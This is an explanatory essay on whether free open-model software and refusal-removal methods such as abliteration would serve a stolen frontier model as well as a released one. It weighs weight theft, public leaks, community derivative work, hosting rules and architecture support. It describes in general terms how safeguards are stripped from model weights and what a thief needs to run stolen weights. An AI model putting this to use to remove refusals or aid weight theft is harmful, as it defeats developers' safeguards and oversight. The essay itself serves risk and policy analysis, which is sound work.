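# Would open-model tools and refusal-removal methods serve a stolen AI model as well as a released one?

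## What is taken when a model is stolen, and what open-model tools do

A large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers. During training, a computer processes enormous amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts these numbers until the model predicts the text well. Training is the expensive part. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost for a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Running the finished model costs far less, and anyone who has the numbers can do it with suitable software and hardware.

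OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their strongest models on machines they control and sell access over the internet. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Meta have released the weights of many of their models for anyone to download. Hobbyists, academics and companies have built a large stock of software and techniques for these downloadable models, most of it free. People use it to shrink models to fit on cheaper machines, train them for new tasks, and remove their refusals of dangerous requests.

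Someone who steals a model that its developer meant to keep private can still get the free tools made for open models. Would those tools work as well for the thief as for people who download a released model? The answer affects how hard a developer should guard its files and how much danger an open release adds. The danger of open releases was in dispute in July 2026, when supporters of open weights published an open letter on their importance. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) covered the letter.

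### The file, and what it needs

A model's weights are numbers that each set how strongly one small unit of the network affects another. Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has about a trillion of them.

To run a model, software needs both its weights and its architecture, the plan for which numbers to multiply and in what order. Kimi K2's architecture includes a rule that only about 32 billion of its trillion weights are used to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). Someone who had all the weights but not that rule could not get a sentence out of them. Developers who publish a model usually also publish code for its architecture, called a reference implementation, which other programmers copy or call from their own programs. These programs include inference engines, which load the weights and run the model efficiently. One free engine, vLLM, runs models from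 many developers.

How much of this does a thief get along with the weights? The American research organisation RAND (2024), in *Securing AI Model Weights*, named just two further things that an attacker with the weights would need: computing power to run the model, and the architecture. It did not expect the second to hold a thief up for long. An architecture is small enough to leave the building in an engineer's head, many more employees need to know it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the structure of the weights themselves. ("Might" is RAND's own word, and a good deal hangs on it.)

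A thief who takes only a model's weights gets little of the know-how that produced them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts weights, which a company can lock up as a single digital object, with the techniques behind them, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Studying the weights reveals some of those techniques.

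The developer's system-level safeguards, such as filters, monitoring and account controls, also stay behind, and a thief has no reason to rebuild them. The situation is much the same for a released model, since people who download one can trivially switch off any filters that came with it, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. But a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests is part of the weights, so it is taken with them.

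Anyone who holds the weights can change them. Fine-tuning is further training on chosen examples, as when a law firm trains a general model on contracts so that it drafts them better. Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights used alongside the unchanged originals, has a similar effect and takes less work. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) describes thousands of volunteers making adapters and similar add-ons for the image generator Stable Diffusion, many of them to get pictures in a particular artistic style. Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, usually with some loss of quality. A trillion weights take up two terabytes at 16 bits each and half a terabyte at 4 bits. Refusal removal alters the weights so that the model stops declining requests, and the best-known kind is called abliteration.

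A changed copy of a model is a derivative model. One of the ten most downloaded models in the year to August 2025 was a compressed, repackaged copy of one of Meta's small Llama models. Longpre and colleagues could credit such downloads to whoever made the copy or to the original developer, and they considered both choices valid.

### Three ways a model gets out

In an open release, the developer posts the weights, so anyone can get a copy and work on the model in public. They can publish a compressed version, write a paper about the model, or sell a service that runs it. Some licences, such as Meta's Llama licences, restrict this, but the work is legitimate and people put their names on it.

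In a private theft, the thief doesn't share the files. The thief might be a criminal group, a rival company or an intelligence service. Outsiders don't have the weights, so they can't work on them.

In a public leak, someone puts the model's files online without permission. Anyone can then hold a copy, just as after a release, and nobody can call the copies back. Bengio and colleagues note that hosting sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, can take a model down, which puts off many casual users, but that a determined person can still find a copy that someone has saved or posted elsewhere. A pseudonymous hobbyist may not care about lacking permission to use a leaked model, but a company with lawyers and a cloud contract probably does, so open work on a leaked model would probably be patchier than work on a released one.

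Writers on the subject do not always distinguish leaks from releases. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety group Concordia AI and the Chinese model developer Z.AI, defines an open-weight model as one whose parameters the public can download. Taken literally, this definition includes leaked models, though the discussion is plainly about models that a developer chose to publish. Bengio and colleagues also discuss models that developers chose to publish, and they deal with theft and leakage separately. The distinction matters here because a leak and a release may attract quite different amounts of help even when they give the same files to the same number of people.

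A thief who keeps a stolen model private can also leak it publicly at any time, and no one can undo the leak. Tse and colleagues make the same point about releases, noting that a developer can open a closed model later but can never undo the release.

Both unauthorised routes have precedents, though counts differ. In 2024, RAND knew of one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day had leaked irreversibly, and cited Meta's LLaMA and a model from the French company Mistral. Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025. That is hard to reconcile with the 2022 break-in that put an image model belonging to the company NovelAI online, unless they meant only the leading developers.

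Distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of someone else's, is not weight theft. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), the NSA, CISA and FBI accused Chinese companies of distilling American models. Those companies collected the models' answers and never held their weights.

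### What outsiders supply after a release

Some of the tools and methods used on a released model existed before its release, and the rest are developed because people can download that particular model.

| What outsiders supply | Example | Was it there before the model got out? |
|---|---|---|
| General software | An inference engine that loads models from many developers | Yes |
| Adaptation of that software to the model | Code that lets an engine handle a new architecture | Yes, if the architecture matches a published one; if not, somebody has to write it |
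| Hosted services | A company that runs the model and charges by the request | No, though the company and its machines were |
| Shared know-how | Papers, guides and forum threads on memory needs or fine-tuning | General lessons yes, lessons about this model no |
| Derivative models | Quantized copies, fine-tuned versions, adapters, copies that no longer refuse | No |

A thief, like anyone else, can use tools that existed before the theft, and can do so without telling anyone. New community work can only happen if the community has the model.

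Many people who run an open model use a copy that somebody else prepared. Longpre and colleagues analyzed 2.2 billion Hugging Face downloads and found that a layer of intermediaries had grown up between developers and users. Three groups that mostly repackage other people's models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. In a sample of popular models that the researchers examined closely, quantized models rose from about 1% of downloads in 2023 to about 12% in 2025. Download counts are only a rough guide to use because automated processes inflate them. For example, vLLM's software tests repeatedly fetch the same small, old model. The researchers removed much of this noise by counting one download per user per day and leaving out models with fewer than 200 downloads in total.

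The same goes for refusal removal. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned to disable the safeguards, and describe models being modified and reposted many times, often across borders. Tse and colleagues point out that one person makes the modified version and a large number of users get it. After a release, most users therefore need only to find a file, not to know how to remove refusals. A thief who keeps the model private has no such file to find and must do the work or hire someone who can, though only once.

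### What "equally well" depends on

The question of whether open-model tools work as well for a stolen model as for a released one has four parts, and their answers may differ.

An inference engine can run a stolen model only if it has code for the model's architecture. If the developer used a published architecture, the thief may only have to convert the files into a format the engine accepts. If the developer used a new one, someone has to write the missing code without a public reference implementation to copy. This is easier for a thief who also took the developer's code, or who can reconstruct the design from the weights, which RAND thought possible.

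A thief may not be able to afford to run a stolen model if it is very large. RAND estimated in 2024 that running a model of that period cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, but that price assumes that somebody already has the machines and keeps them busy, and a thief has to get hold of the machines first. According to Tse and colleagues, the largest open models take so much computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune that misuse of them is mainly a risk from well-resourced actors. Ordinary users of open models work with much smaller ones. The median model that people downloaded in 2025 had 406 million weights, by the count of Longpre and colleagues, roughly one 2,500th as many as Kimi K2. A large released model is also hard to run, but someone who can't run it can pay a hosting company to do so. To do the same, a thief would have to hand the stolen weights to the host.

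Thousands of modified models show that refusal removal works on many open models, but whether it would work on a stolen one is less certain. A stolen model may be much larger, and its developer may have trained it to refuse in a way that the people who wrote the public methods never encountered. Casper and colleagues hold that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that a developer can at best make this onerous. If they are right, the open questions are how onerous it would be and how much of the model's ability would survive.

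Whether the holder of a stolen model needs new community work, and can get it, depends on who the holder is. Bengio and colleagues think that the people who might want to steal a model range from amateur hackers to nation-states. An intelligence service with its own engineers and data centre can make its own quantized copies and write its own adapters, so it would have little need for volunteers. An amateur with a stolen two-terabyte file and a desktop computer would need their help badly, but would have to share the file to get it.

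## The argument that the tools are already there for any model

Free software for running and altering open models will be available whether or not a particular developer publishes its next model. A defender of a release can therefore argue that critics blame it for too much. People who compress the new model, retrain it and remove its refusals will largely use programs that were already online, and a thief could have used the same programs on a stolen copy.

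No author seems to have published the whole of this argument. Its premises are in print, mostly in work by people who were arguing about something else. Assembled in its strongest form, it goes like this:

1. Software for running, compressing and fine-tuning open models is public, and so many people hold copies that nobody can recall it.
2. Other people have already paid for it. The cost is sunk, meaning that no later decision can get it back.
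3. The software runs on the user's own machines and does not check where a model came from.
4. Thieves can steal closed models.
5. So a thief whose stolen model is compatible with the software gets the use of it for nothing, as a downloader does.
6. So the help that existing tools give is not a harm peculiar to releasing one more model.

The conclusion is about marginal risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes as the added risk of releasing a model openly, compared with the risks that existing alternatives already pose. It claims only that tools that existed before a release should not be counted as part of the risk the release adds. A defender of this argument can still think a release dangerous, because it gives everybody the model and outsiders then make new things for it.

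### Where the premises come from

The argument's premises about software come mostly from people who were worried about it. Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023), in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*, warned that fine-tuning was getting easier for everybody, including small violent groups. They collected research that had reduced the resources it requires. One adapter method cut the number of weights to train in GPT-3, which has 175 billion, by a factor of about 10,000, apparently without making the result worse. A later method that combined adapters with quantization cut the memory requirement by a factor of fifteen. Both are in public papers, which a thief can read as easily as anyone. Chan and colleagues also thought that writing fine-tuning code would be a minor obstacle because there are so many tutorials and free frameworks. They thought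 finding training data for a dangerous skill would be harder, but it is equally hard for a thief and for someone who downloads a released model.

Their reason for writing only about downloadable models slightly weakens the argument. They reasoned that the code for running and fine-tuning such a model usually comes with the weights or is "straightforward to implement". Someone who steals only a closed model's weights has to rely on the code being straightforward to implement, which is a much less safe assumption when the design is new, hence the word "compatible".

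The tools also keep improving after the theft. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) examined cheap improvements to finished models, such as connecting them to other software, and estimated how much more training computation would have produced the same gain. Most were equivalent to increasing training computation more than fivefold, and many to increasing it more than twentyfold. The paper predicted that more such methods would follow. Someone who stole a model in 2024 can apply any methods others have published since, without stealing anything again.

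Legitimate use shows that the software works in private. After a security incident in July 2026, Hugging Face analysed the evidence with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this kept the attacker's data, and the credentials in it, from leaving the company. A thief would benefit from the same privacy. The developers of an inference engine could in principle add a check on a model's origin, but the code is open and anyone could delete the check. They could also forbid use with stolen models in the licence, but only people who care about licences would comply.

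The premise that thieves can steal closed models has prominent supporters. In July 2026 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration considered acting against open models. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* describes an industry letter as a response to that shock. The letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July and began with 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. The letter warns against relying only on closed models because "they can be breached, misused, or fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect". It does not discuss tools, so it supports only the premise that closed models can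 be stolen. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made a more specific version of the point in July 2024. TIME quoted him as writing that most technology companies fell far short of the security they would need to stop China from stealing advanced weights.

Not every breach gives a thief a model file that these tools can use. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported in April 2026 that outsiders had got into a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous to release, apparently by guessing where it was. Despite the headline, the outsiders reportedly gained access to the model, not a file they could load into an inference engine. The public record of outright theft of a leading developer's weights is thin, as the first section described.

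How often models are stolen matters less than it seems to, because the argument about tools concerns only what a thief could do with a stolen model. It matters a great deal to the bolder claim that there is little point in keeping models closed because they will get out anyway. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) forecast that leaks would be frequent, since the files were usually smaller than 256 gigabytes and easy to share untraceably. Leaks of leading models have been rare since then, and the files have grown to terabytes. The paper also contains what may be the closest published version of the argument about tools: if a developer publishes a model's training code and someone then leaks its weights, the public in effect has an open model.

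### What Amodei's reply touches

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, answered the letter on 27 July in a statement that Anthropic published. The company had not signed the letter, and critics including David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, had accused it of using safety to protect its business. Amodei denied ever advocating a ban and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought other open models could be riskier than closed ones because it is very difficult to put guardrails on them or monitor their use, and because nobody can withdraw the weights once they are out.

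None of this contradicts the premise that the tools are already available. Amodei was writing about weights, which nobody can withdraw because too many people hold copies. Nobody can recall an inference engine for the same reason. The complaints about guardrails and monitoring apply to a stolen model as well as a released one, and they distinguish both from a closed model whose weights stay private.

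The reply does bear on what else should be counted against a release. Casper and colleagues note that a developer that finds a hazard in a closed model can patch the model or pull it from distribution. OpenAI could not do that with its open model gpt-oss-120b, which has more than three million downloads a month. After a private theft, the developer keeps its control over every user except the thief, which is a large difference from a release and does not depend on who can use vLLM.

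The letter's signatories concede that released weights are beyond the developer's reach and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They disagree with Amodei about whether wide access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and gives the example that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to roll out. Amodei would settle such questions by testing every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, before release. The growth of the tools complicates this, because testers can only try methods that exist at the time. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* suggests that evaluators may also need to consider what later enhancements could unlock.

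### One release, or a policy on releases

For a developer deciding whether to release one model, it is almost right to call the existing tools "sunk", because the decision can't remove them. A release can add to them, since outsiders will adapt their software to the model and publish what they learn, which may help a later thief. If the model's architecture is ordinary, the addition is probably tiny.

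This reasoning goes wrong when everyone who releases a model uses it. A reader's comment on the LessWrong forum post *marginal risk is bs* illustrates this with three hypothetical developers, each with an 80% chance of building an AI that could kill everyone. Whoever gets there first has only a 10% chance of having made it safe. The chance of disaster is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2³), or about 89%. With two developers, it is 0.9 × (1 − 0.2²), or about 86%. Each of the three can therefore truthfully say that it adds less than three percentage points to the risk from the other two. Those additions total less than nine points, but if all three developers stopped, the entire 89% risk would disappear.

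The commenter calls the example oversimplified, and it concerns building dangerous AI rather than writing free software, but the same reasoning applies. Given everyone else's releases, each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds almost nothing to the tools, yet the tools are as good as they are because of all those releases. The post makes the same distinction, objecting to "marginal risk" as an institution and a policy, not to individuals who reason that way.

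Researchers who study company safety policies have made the same complaint about risk in general. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks referred to marginal risk relative to competitors' models. Each company may correctly judge its own contribution small while the total risk rises unnoticed, which the paper calls a "boiling frog" dynamic. One of the frameworks, Google DeepMind's, bears directly on theft. As of September 2025, it allowed for adjusting the security around a model whose abilities did not differ meaningfully from those of public models with weaker security. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of the leading developers, acknowledges the danger of "risk creep", but also notes that a developer that holds itself to a fixed historical standard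 could fall behind others who proceed with fewer safeguards. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) rejects judging an open release by comparison with the developer's previous one.

Open releases have contributed to these tools. In *The Use of Open Models in Research*, Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles (2025) identified more than 250 publications that used open models in ways that required the weights, including compressing models, combining them and testing hardware. Some of that work ends up in software that anyone can use. Chan and colleagues pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI had about 375 employees and Anthropic about 160, so even rich developers could pursue only a few projects at once, while the open community could try many.

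Some of the tools would have appeared anyway, though possibly years later. Companies that sell access to closed models want to run them cheaply, and techniques pass between the open and closed sides in both directions, as *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) describes. Chan and colleagues faced a similar objection, that dangerous abilities would spread regardless as training got cheaper. They calculated that if a model cost $100 million to train and the cost halved every nine months, it would take about twelve years to reach $1,000, and thought society could put those years to good use. A delay in the tools would also be useful, though nobody seems to have estimated its length.

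Software also goes out of date unless people keep updating it. If every open release stopped tomorrow, today's programs would still run models with today's designs, but a model stolen in 2030 might have an architecture that no public code supports.

The answer therefore depends on how many releases the decision-maker controls. A company controls its own, and a government controls those within its borders. After Kimi K3, it is hard to believe that an American restriction would stop the tools from improving, so one country has almost as little influence over them as one company does. Amodei says that safety testing would have to be global to be effective, and would have to include even the Chinese Communist Party. A policy meant to slow the tools would also have to be global.

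Such a policy could also backfire, because open releases lower the reward for theft. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, reasons that another state might pay over $100 million for stolen weights, but that the weights are worth much less if open models are only a couple of months behind. The gap is probably wider, as *Open Questions On Open Weights*, from Astral Codex Ten, put it at about six months in August 2026. Banerjee makes an exception for a model that its developer has not yet released and that greatly speeds up AI research. A thief would still want that model and would still have the free tools to run it.

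## The argument that a stolen model draws no community work

A released model gets more than free tools. Once people can download it, some of them fix its bugs, publish compressed copies, train it for tasks its developer ignored, and share what they learn. A critic of open release can accept that existing software would serve a thief well and still object that the thief misses all this later work, because it requires many people who have the same file and can discuss it freely.

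The critic can add that a thief has no good way to get community work on the model, because sharing it with outsiders means no longer being the only one who has it. If the critic is right, a privately held stolen model differs a good deal from an openly released one, even when the same software runs both.

### What outsiders do after a release

*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (2025), a study of 14 open language model projects, describes how people adapt a released model to a language or a field, compress it, alter it to suit particular hardware, or use it to train smaller models. Many upload the results for others to use. People also report how the model behaves in practice through GitHub bug reports, Hugging Face discussion pages, Discord, Slack and Reddit. Some of these reports reach the developer.

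Community debugging works because everyone has the same file. If a model starts repeating itself in long conversations, one user reports it, others check whether it happens on their machines, and one of them might find that the inference engine misreads a setting. Someone working alone with a stolen copy can't easily tell whether the fault lies in the engine, the file conversion or the model. They also can't ask the developer or get its later corrections.

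Even an unremarkable model can draw a large amount of community work. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026), a paper about repairing the safeguards of fine-tuned models, counts derivatives on Hugging Face. About eight months after Alibaba posted a base model with 1.7 billion weights, the site listed 234 fine-tuned versions, 26 quantized versions, 10 adapters and 2 merges (models made by combining the weights of several others). The paper's search for derivatives of four small base models and their close relatives found 2,688. Most were probably somebody's experiment and of little use to anyone else.

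Most people who use an open model leave this work to others, who are less and less often companies. Across the 851,000 models that Longpre and colleagues examined, companies' share of downloads fell from about 70% before 2022 to 37% in 2025, while unaffiliated individuals' share rose from 17% to 39%. Among models less than a year old, the LM Studio community, a group that repackages other people's models, had 16.4% of downloads in the year to August 2025, compared with 9.6% for DeepSeek. The researchers liken such groups to cloud providers because they turn a developer's model into a form others can easily run.

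This division of labour matters most when there are many users, since one group can save a million people from each having to make a compressed copy. A thief working alone has to make only one, which a competent engineer would find tedious but someone who has only ever downloaded finished files may not be able to do.

The study does not show how much more capable the outsiders' work makes a model. The popularity of a compressed copy shows only that people wanted a model that would fit on their machines. Longpre and colleagues state in a later version of the study that downloads do not directly measure how people use a model.

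### How much better the model gets

In *Is Open Source the Future of AI?*, Vake, Šinik and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the improvement using the Open LLM Leaderboard, a Hugging Face ranking of models that people submitted for testing on six public benchmarks, including school mathematics and common-sense reasoning. They identified each entry's base model and compared the two models' average scores.

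Outsiders improved the 8-billion-weight version of Llama 3 by more than 10% within days of its release. Mistral's 7-billion-weight model and the first Llama gained about 15% over a longer period. Microsoft's Phi 3 hardly improved at all, perhaps because Microsoft had already made most of the possible improvements, or because fewer people were interested in it. After adjusting for a model's popularity, the researchers concluded that the community seems to use up most of the helpful approaches in about a month.

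These figures could be too high or too low. The leaderboard ranked models by their scores on known tests, and more than 300 entries listed Mistral as their base, so luck and tuning for the tests probably raised the best scores. On the other hand, the researchers left out merged models because they could not tell which contributor deserved the credit. Some were merges of other merges, with the same base model used at several steps. Vake and colleagues also leave open whether the benchmarks reflect real-world performance. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and the ones with large gains were small.

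Phi 3 is probably the best guide to a model stolen from a leading company. Such a company sells access to its model and has already trained it heavily for the tasks customers pay for, so volunteers would find less to improve than they did in Llama 3. A thief working in secret, without volunteers, would therefore miss little improvement in general ability. The thief could miss more in narrow uses that six general tests would not measure, such as a language the developer neglected.

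Outsiders are also limited in what they can do with a released model. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024), in *Open-Access AI*, compare open models with open-source software, where an outsider can send a correction to the original project or take the project in a new direction. They argue that neither works when a developer publishes only the weights. Nobody can confidently predict what a proposed change to the weights would do without understanding the training data, or rebuild the model without having that data. In their example, even a brilliant engineer outside Meta could not have used Llama 2 to build Llama 3. Outsiders' improvements therefore tend to end up in many separate copies instead of building up in one, and merging the copies only partly solves this.

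The community is also smaller than the word suggests. Of the 1,829 authors that Vake and colleagues found on the leaderboard, the most active 200 had made about half of the models, and most projects had a single contributor. This weakens the claim that the thief needs a crowd, since a few capable paid workers might do much of the same work. But they couldn't easily match the number of attempts. Nobody knew in advance which of the 300 or so Mistral derivatives would turn out best, and volunteers made all of them at no cost to Mistral.

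### The thief's dilemma

A stolen model is worth most to a thief while no other outsider has it. A rival company wants an advantage over its competitors, and an intelligence service wants the victim not to know about the theft. If the thief posts the files, competitors get the model for free, and the developer learns of the theft and can fix the security flaw before the thief comes back for the next model. The developer can also compare the posted files with its own saved versions, which may show roughly when the thief took them and who had access at the time.

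Keeping the files secret avoids all this, but the thief then gets help only from people who are paid or loyal. The thief can share the model with a few trusted people, but any of them could copy it, sell it or post it publicly. Since a small group contributes only its own members' work, taking that risk makes sense only if the helpers are very good.

A thief can also ask for advice without showing anyone the file, by asking about an error message in a public thread on an inference engine and pretending to work on an ordinary open model. This should work quite well if the stolen model closely resembles a published one. If its design is unusual, an honest description of the problem may reveal what the model is.

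Some thieves don't face this dilemma. A hacker who wants to embarrass a company, or who believes that models should be free, loses nothing by posting the files. A state with its own engineers may not need volunteers. The stolen model may also program well enough to do some of the engineering itself. The dilemma is most serious for thieves such as a criminal group or a modest company that wants to profit from the model quietly and lacks the staff to maintain it.

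### Why legitimate helpers stay away

If the thief does share the model, the usual sites for sharing models have rules against it. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) require uploaders to promise that they own what they post or have the right to post it. The company can remove anything at its discretion, and uploaders agree to cover its costs if their use of the site leads to a legal claim. ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Terms of Service* (2026), from a service that tracks company policies, shows that the promise of ownership was still in force in May 2026. GitHub's *Acceptable Use Policies* forbid content that infringes any proprietary right, including trade secrets and copyright, and allow GitHub to suspend accounts.

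ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process* describes how Hugging Face applies the takedown procedure in American copyright law. If an owner sends a notice that meets the legal requirements, Hugging Face tells the uploader and disables the files. If the uploader objects, the owner has 14 business days to take legal action to keep the files from going back up. Few thieves would object, since doing so invites a lawsuit. It is unsettled whether copyright covers weights, because a computer produces them and nobody writes them, but the platforms can enforce their own rules either way. NovelAI, the image-generation company whose model leaked in 2022, appears in Hugging Face's public *takedown-notices* record in November of that year.

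Enforcement can be patchy. In November, Stokel-Walker (2026) reported in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that Hugging Face had hosted more than 6,500 models in July that were labelled as having their safeguards removed. Its policy prohibits models designed for breaking into systems. In October it took down one that its maker had openly marketed for cyberattacks, but it left up other models from the same person and did not explain why. Most of the labelled models are presumably altered copies of models that a developer chose to release, so an owner seldom demands their removal. The owner of a stolen model would have lawyers and a strong motive, and would probably get a faster response.

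Companies also have legal and security reasons for caution. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, says worries about intellectual property and licences are among the reasons some organisations may avoid even legitimately open models. A stolen model has no licence, and nobody reputable vouches for its files. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) describes a security researcher's scan of all 3.27 million public model collections on the site in November 2026. Five contained a hidden program for taking over Windows computers, and people had downloaded them 2,428 times. That is a tiny share of the collections, but the largest of the campaigns used models advertised as "uncensored", and a famous stolen model would make even better bait.

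Paid fine-tuning and hosting are awkward for both the thief and the provider, because the provider has to receive the weights. Hugging Face sells both services, and its terms require accurate account information. The terms promise reasonable measures to keep private files confidential but let the company access or share them as its privacy policy permits. A thief who bought either service would leave the file and a payment record with a company that has good reason to cooperate with the victim. The thief would be relying on the company not to recognize the stolen model, and it might not, particularly if the model looked much like a public one.

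University research has to be public to count. A paper names its authors and the model they used, and other laboratories could check the results only by obtaining the stolen files themselves. Few university lawyers would approve such work. Posting on a forum under a pseudonym is much easier, so a leaked model would probably attract plenty of practical tips but far less careful testing.

### A public leak can still draw work

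None of these obstacles stops people who don't need a respectable platform or employer. In spring 2026 Anthropic accidentally published internal source code for Claude Code, a programming tool that works with its Claude models. *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices* (Jenkins, 2026) reports that the release contained about 512,000 lines, which GitHub users soon copied. GitHub first reported acting against a network of about 8,100 code repositories, but APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic then narrowed its demand to one repository and 96 copies of it. *Claude's code* (2026), a University of Hong Kong notice, says a rewritten version became the fastest-downloaded project in GitHub's history.

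Takedown notices did not keep people from working on the leaked code, but that code came in a file of about 60 megabytes that a programmer could read and rewrite. Nobody can read a trillion weights and write a different set that works the same way, so outsiders would have to keep sharing the original weights or an altered copy.

A stolen model might well draw community work. In 2025 Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models that imitate real people. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, a Discord group with hundreds of members tracked down the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, and some members shared software to do this in batches. Reuploading files takes much less skill than improving a model, but it keeps them available to people who can improve them.

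A model's size probably matters more than its legal status. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own machines, notes that people can coordinate around shared open-source work only if it is cheap to run and distribute, which most recently released large models are not. On the leaderboard that Vake and colleagues studied, models with at most 15 billion weights accounted for about 85% of downloads. Longpre and colleagues found that developers were making larger models faster than most users could adopt them, with a lag that may exceed a year.

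Hosting companies help a large released model draw community work, because their customers can test it, write about it and build on it without owning the hardware to run it. These companies are among the businesses with the most to lose from handling stolen files. So a leaked model small enough for a home computer might get nearly as much attention as a released one, while a leaked model with a trillion weights would depend on the few people who have the hardware and are willing to take the risk.

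A developer's attitude to a leak can also change. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that Meta at first fought the spread of its leaked LLaMA weights in March 2023, then in July released the successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. After that, outsiders who wanted to work on a Llama model had a legitimate one. Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to their strongest models, so they would have more reason than Meta to keep fighting a leak.

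## Whether existing software can load and run a stolen model

A thief who gets no help from volunteers has to use existing software, so the first thing that matters is whether that software supports the stolen model's architecture. Programs called model-agnostic contain code for many architectures and let the user run them all with the same commands, but they can't run every model. For example, llamafile packs a model and the software to run it into a single file. According to *llamafile v0.10.5*, it can run only the models that its built-in copy of llama.cpp supports. llama.cpp is a free inference engine, popular with people who run compressed models at home, and somebody has to write support for each new architecture before it works there.

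### How one published design reaches many tools

Much of the code for open architectures is based on a single library, Hugging Face's Transformers. It holds reference implementations of more than 400 architectures, according to Cuenca's 2026 conference talk, *Write Once, Run Everywhere with PyTorch Transformers*. Inference engines, quantizers and fine-tuning libraries typically start from its version of a model. Hugging Face says in *Transformers* that once the library supports a model, most training frameworks and inference engines will work with it too.

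Software for running language models adds support for a model in two ways. Contributors to llama.cpp rewrite each model's code in C++, and contributors to mlx-lm, which runs language models on Apple's chips, also write their own versions. vLLM and a similar engine, SGLang, can instead call the model's existing Transformers code, substituting their own faster routines for attention, the step that determines which earlier words are relevant to the next one.

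It has also become easier to add a model whose design is close to one the software already supports. Cuenca says that a new model used to take more than 6,000 lines of code in Transformers and now takes about 200, because the contributor writes only the differences from an existing model. In Cuenca's example, OLMo 2 reuses Llama's attention code and adds two normalisation steps (rescalings that keep the numbers in a sensible range).

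Modular, a software company outside Hugging Face, reports much the same about its own engine, MAX. Its *Model bring-up workflow* says that most publicly released models are close enough to a design MAX already has that a user only needs to rename some weights or change a few settings. Alibaba's Qwen2 differs structurally from Llama 3 in one small respect, which MAX handles with a single line of code.

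A stolen model of this kind would be about as easy to load as a downloaded one. Miqu, the leaked Mistral model, had the same architecture as Llama 2, so existing tools could run it. But Modular's observation covers only models that developers chose to publish, which are a biased sample. Developers who publish a model want people to use it, so they have a good reason to pick a design that vLLM supports or soon could. A company that serves a closed model with its own software doesn't need outside programs to be able to load it. Open and closed models do share some techniques, so closed designs are unlikely to be completely different from public ones, but only their developers know how much they differ.

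Existing software would help a thief even if the stolen model had a new design. Somebody would first have to write one working implementation that follows Transformers' conventions, but vLLM and SGLang could then use it without further porting.

### What the file may lack

Common formats for weights files store a name and a shape with each block of weights. In Modular's examples, the names identify the layer and the block's role in it, such as the query projection in layer 0's attention. Someone with the file can count the layers and see how big they are, though a company's internal names may be less helpful. The names don't specify what computations to perform with the weights.

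Running Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which Alibaba released in August 2026, requires information that is not in its weights. LMSYS's *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (2026) describes a table of about 51 billion weights that gives the model extra information about common phrases. For each token, a fixed rule converts the last two or three tokens into the numbers of the 16 rows the model reads. Someone who had the table but not the rule would not know which rows to read. The model also sends each token through ten of its 512 specialised sub-networks. A thief could count the sub-networks in the file, but the number ten is a setting that the weights don't include.

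Published models come with a short configuration file that records such settings, and software often doesn't report mistakes in it. Modular warns that if any of four basic values is wrong, such as the number of layers or the longest text the model can handle, MAX sets aside the wrong amount of working memory and the model runs anyway, producing incoherent text. The same happens if the code uses a fixed normalisation step where the model had learned one. A thief could tell from the gibberish that a model was badly misconfigured, but the gibberish would give little indication of which setting was wrong.

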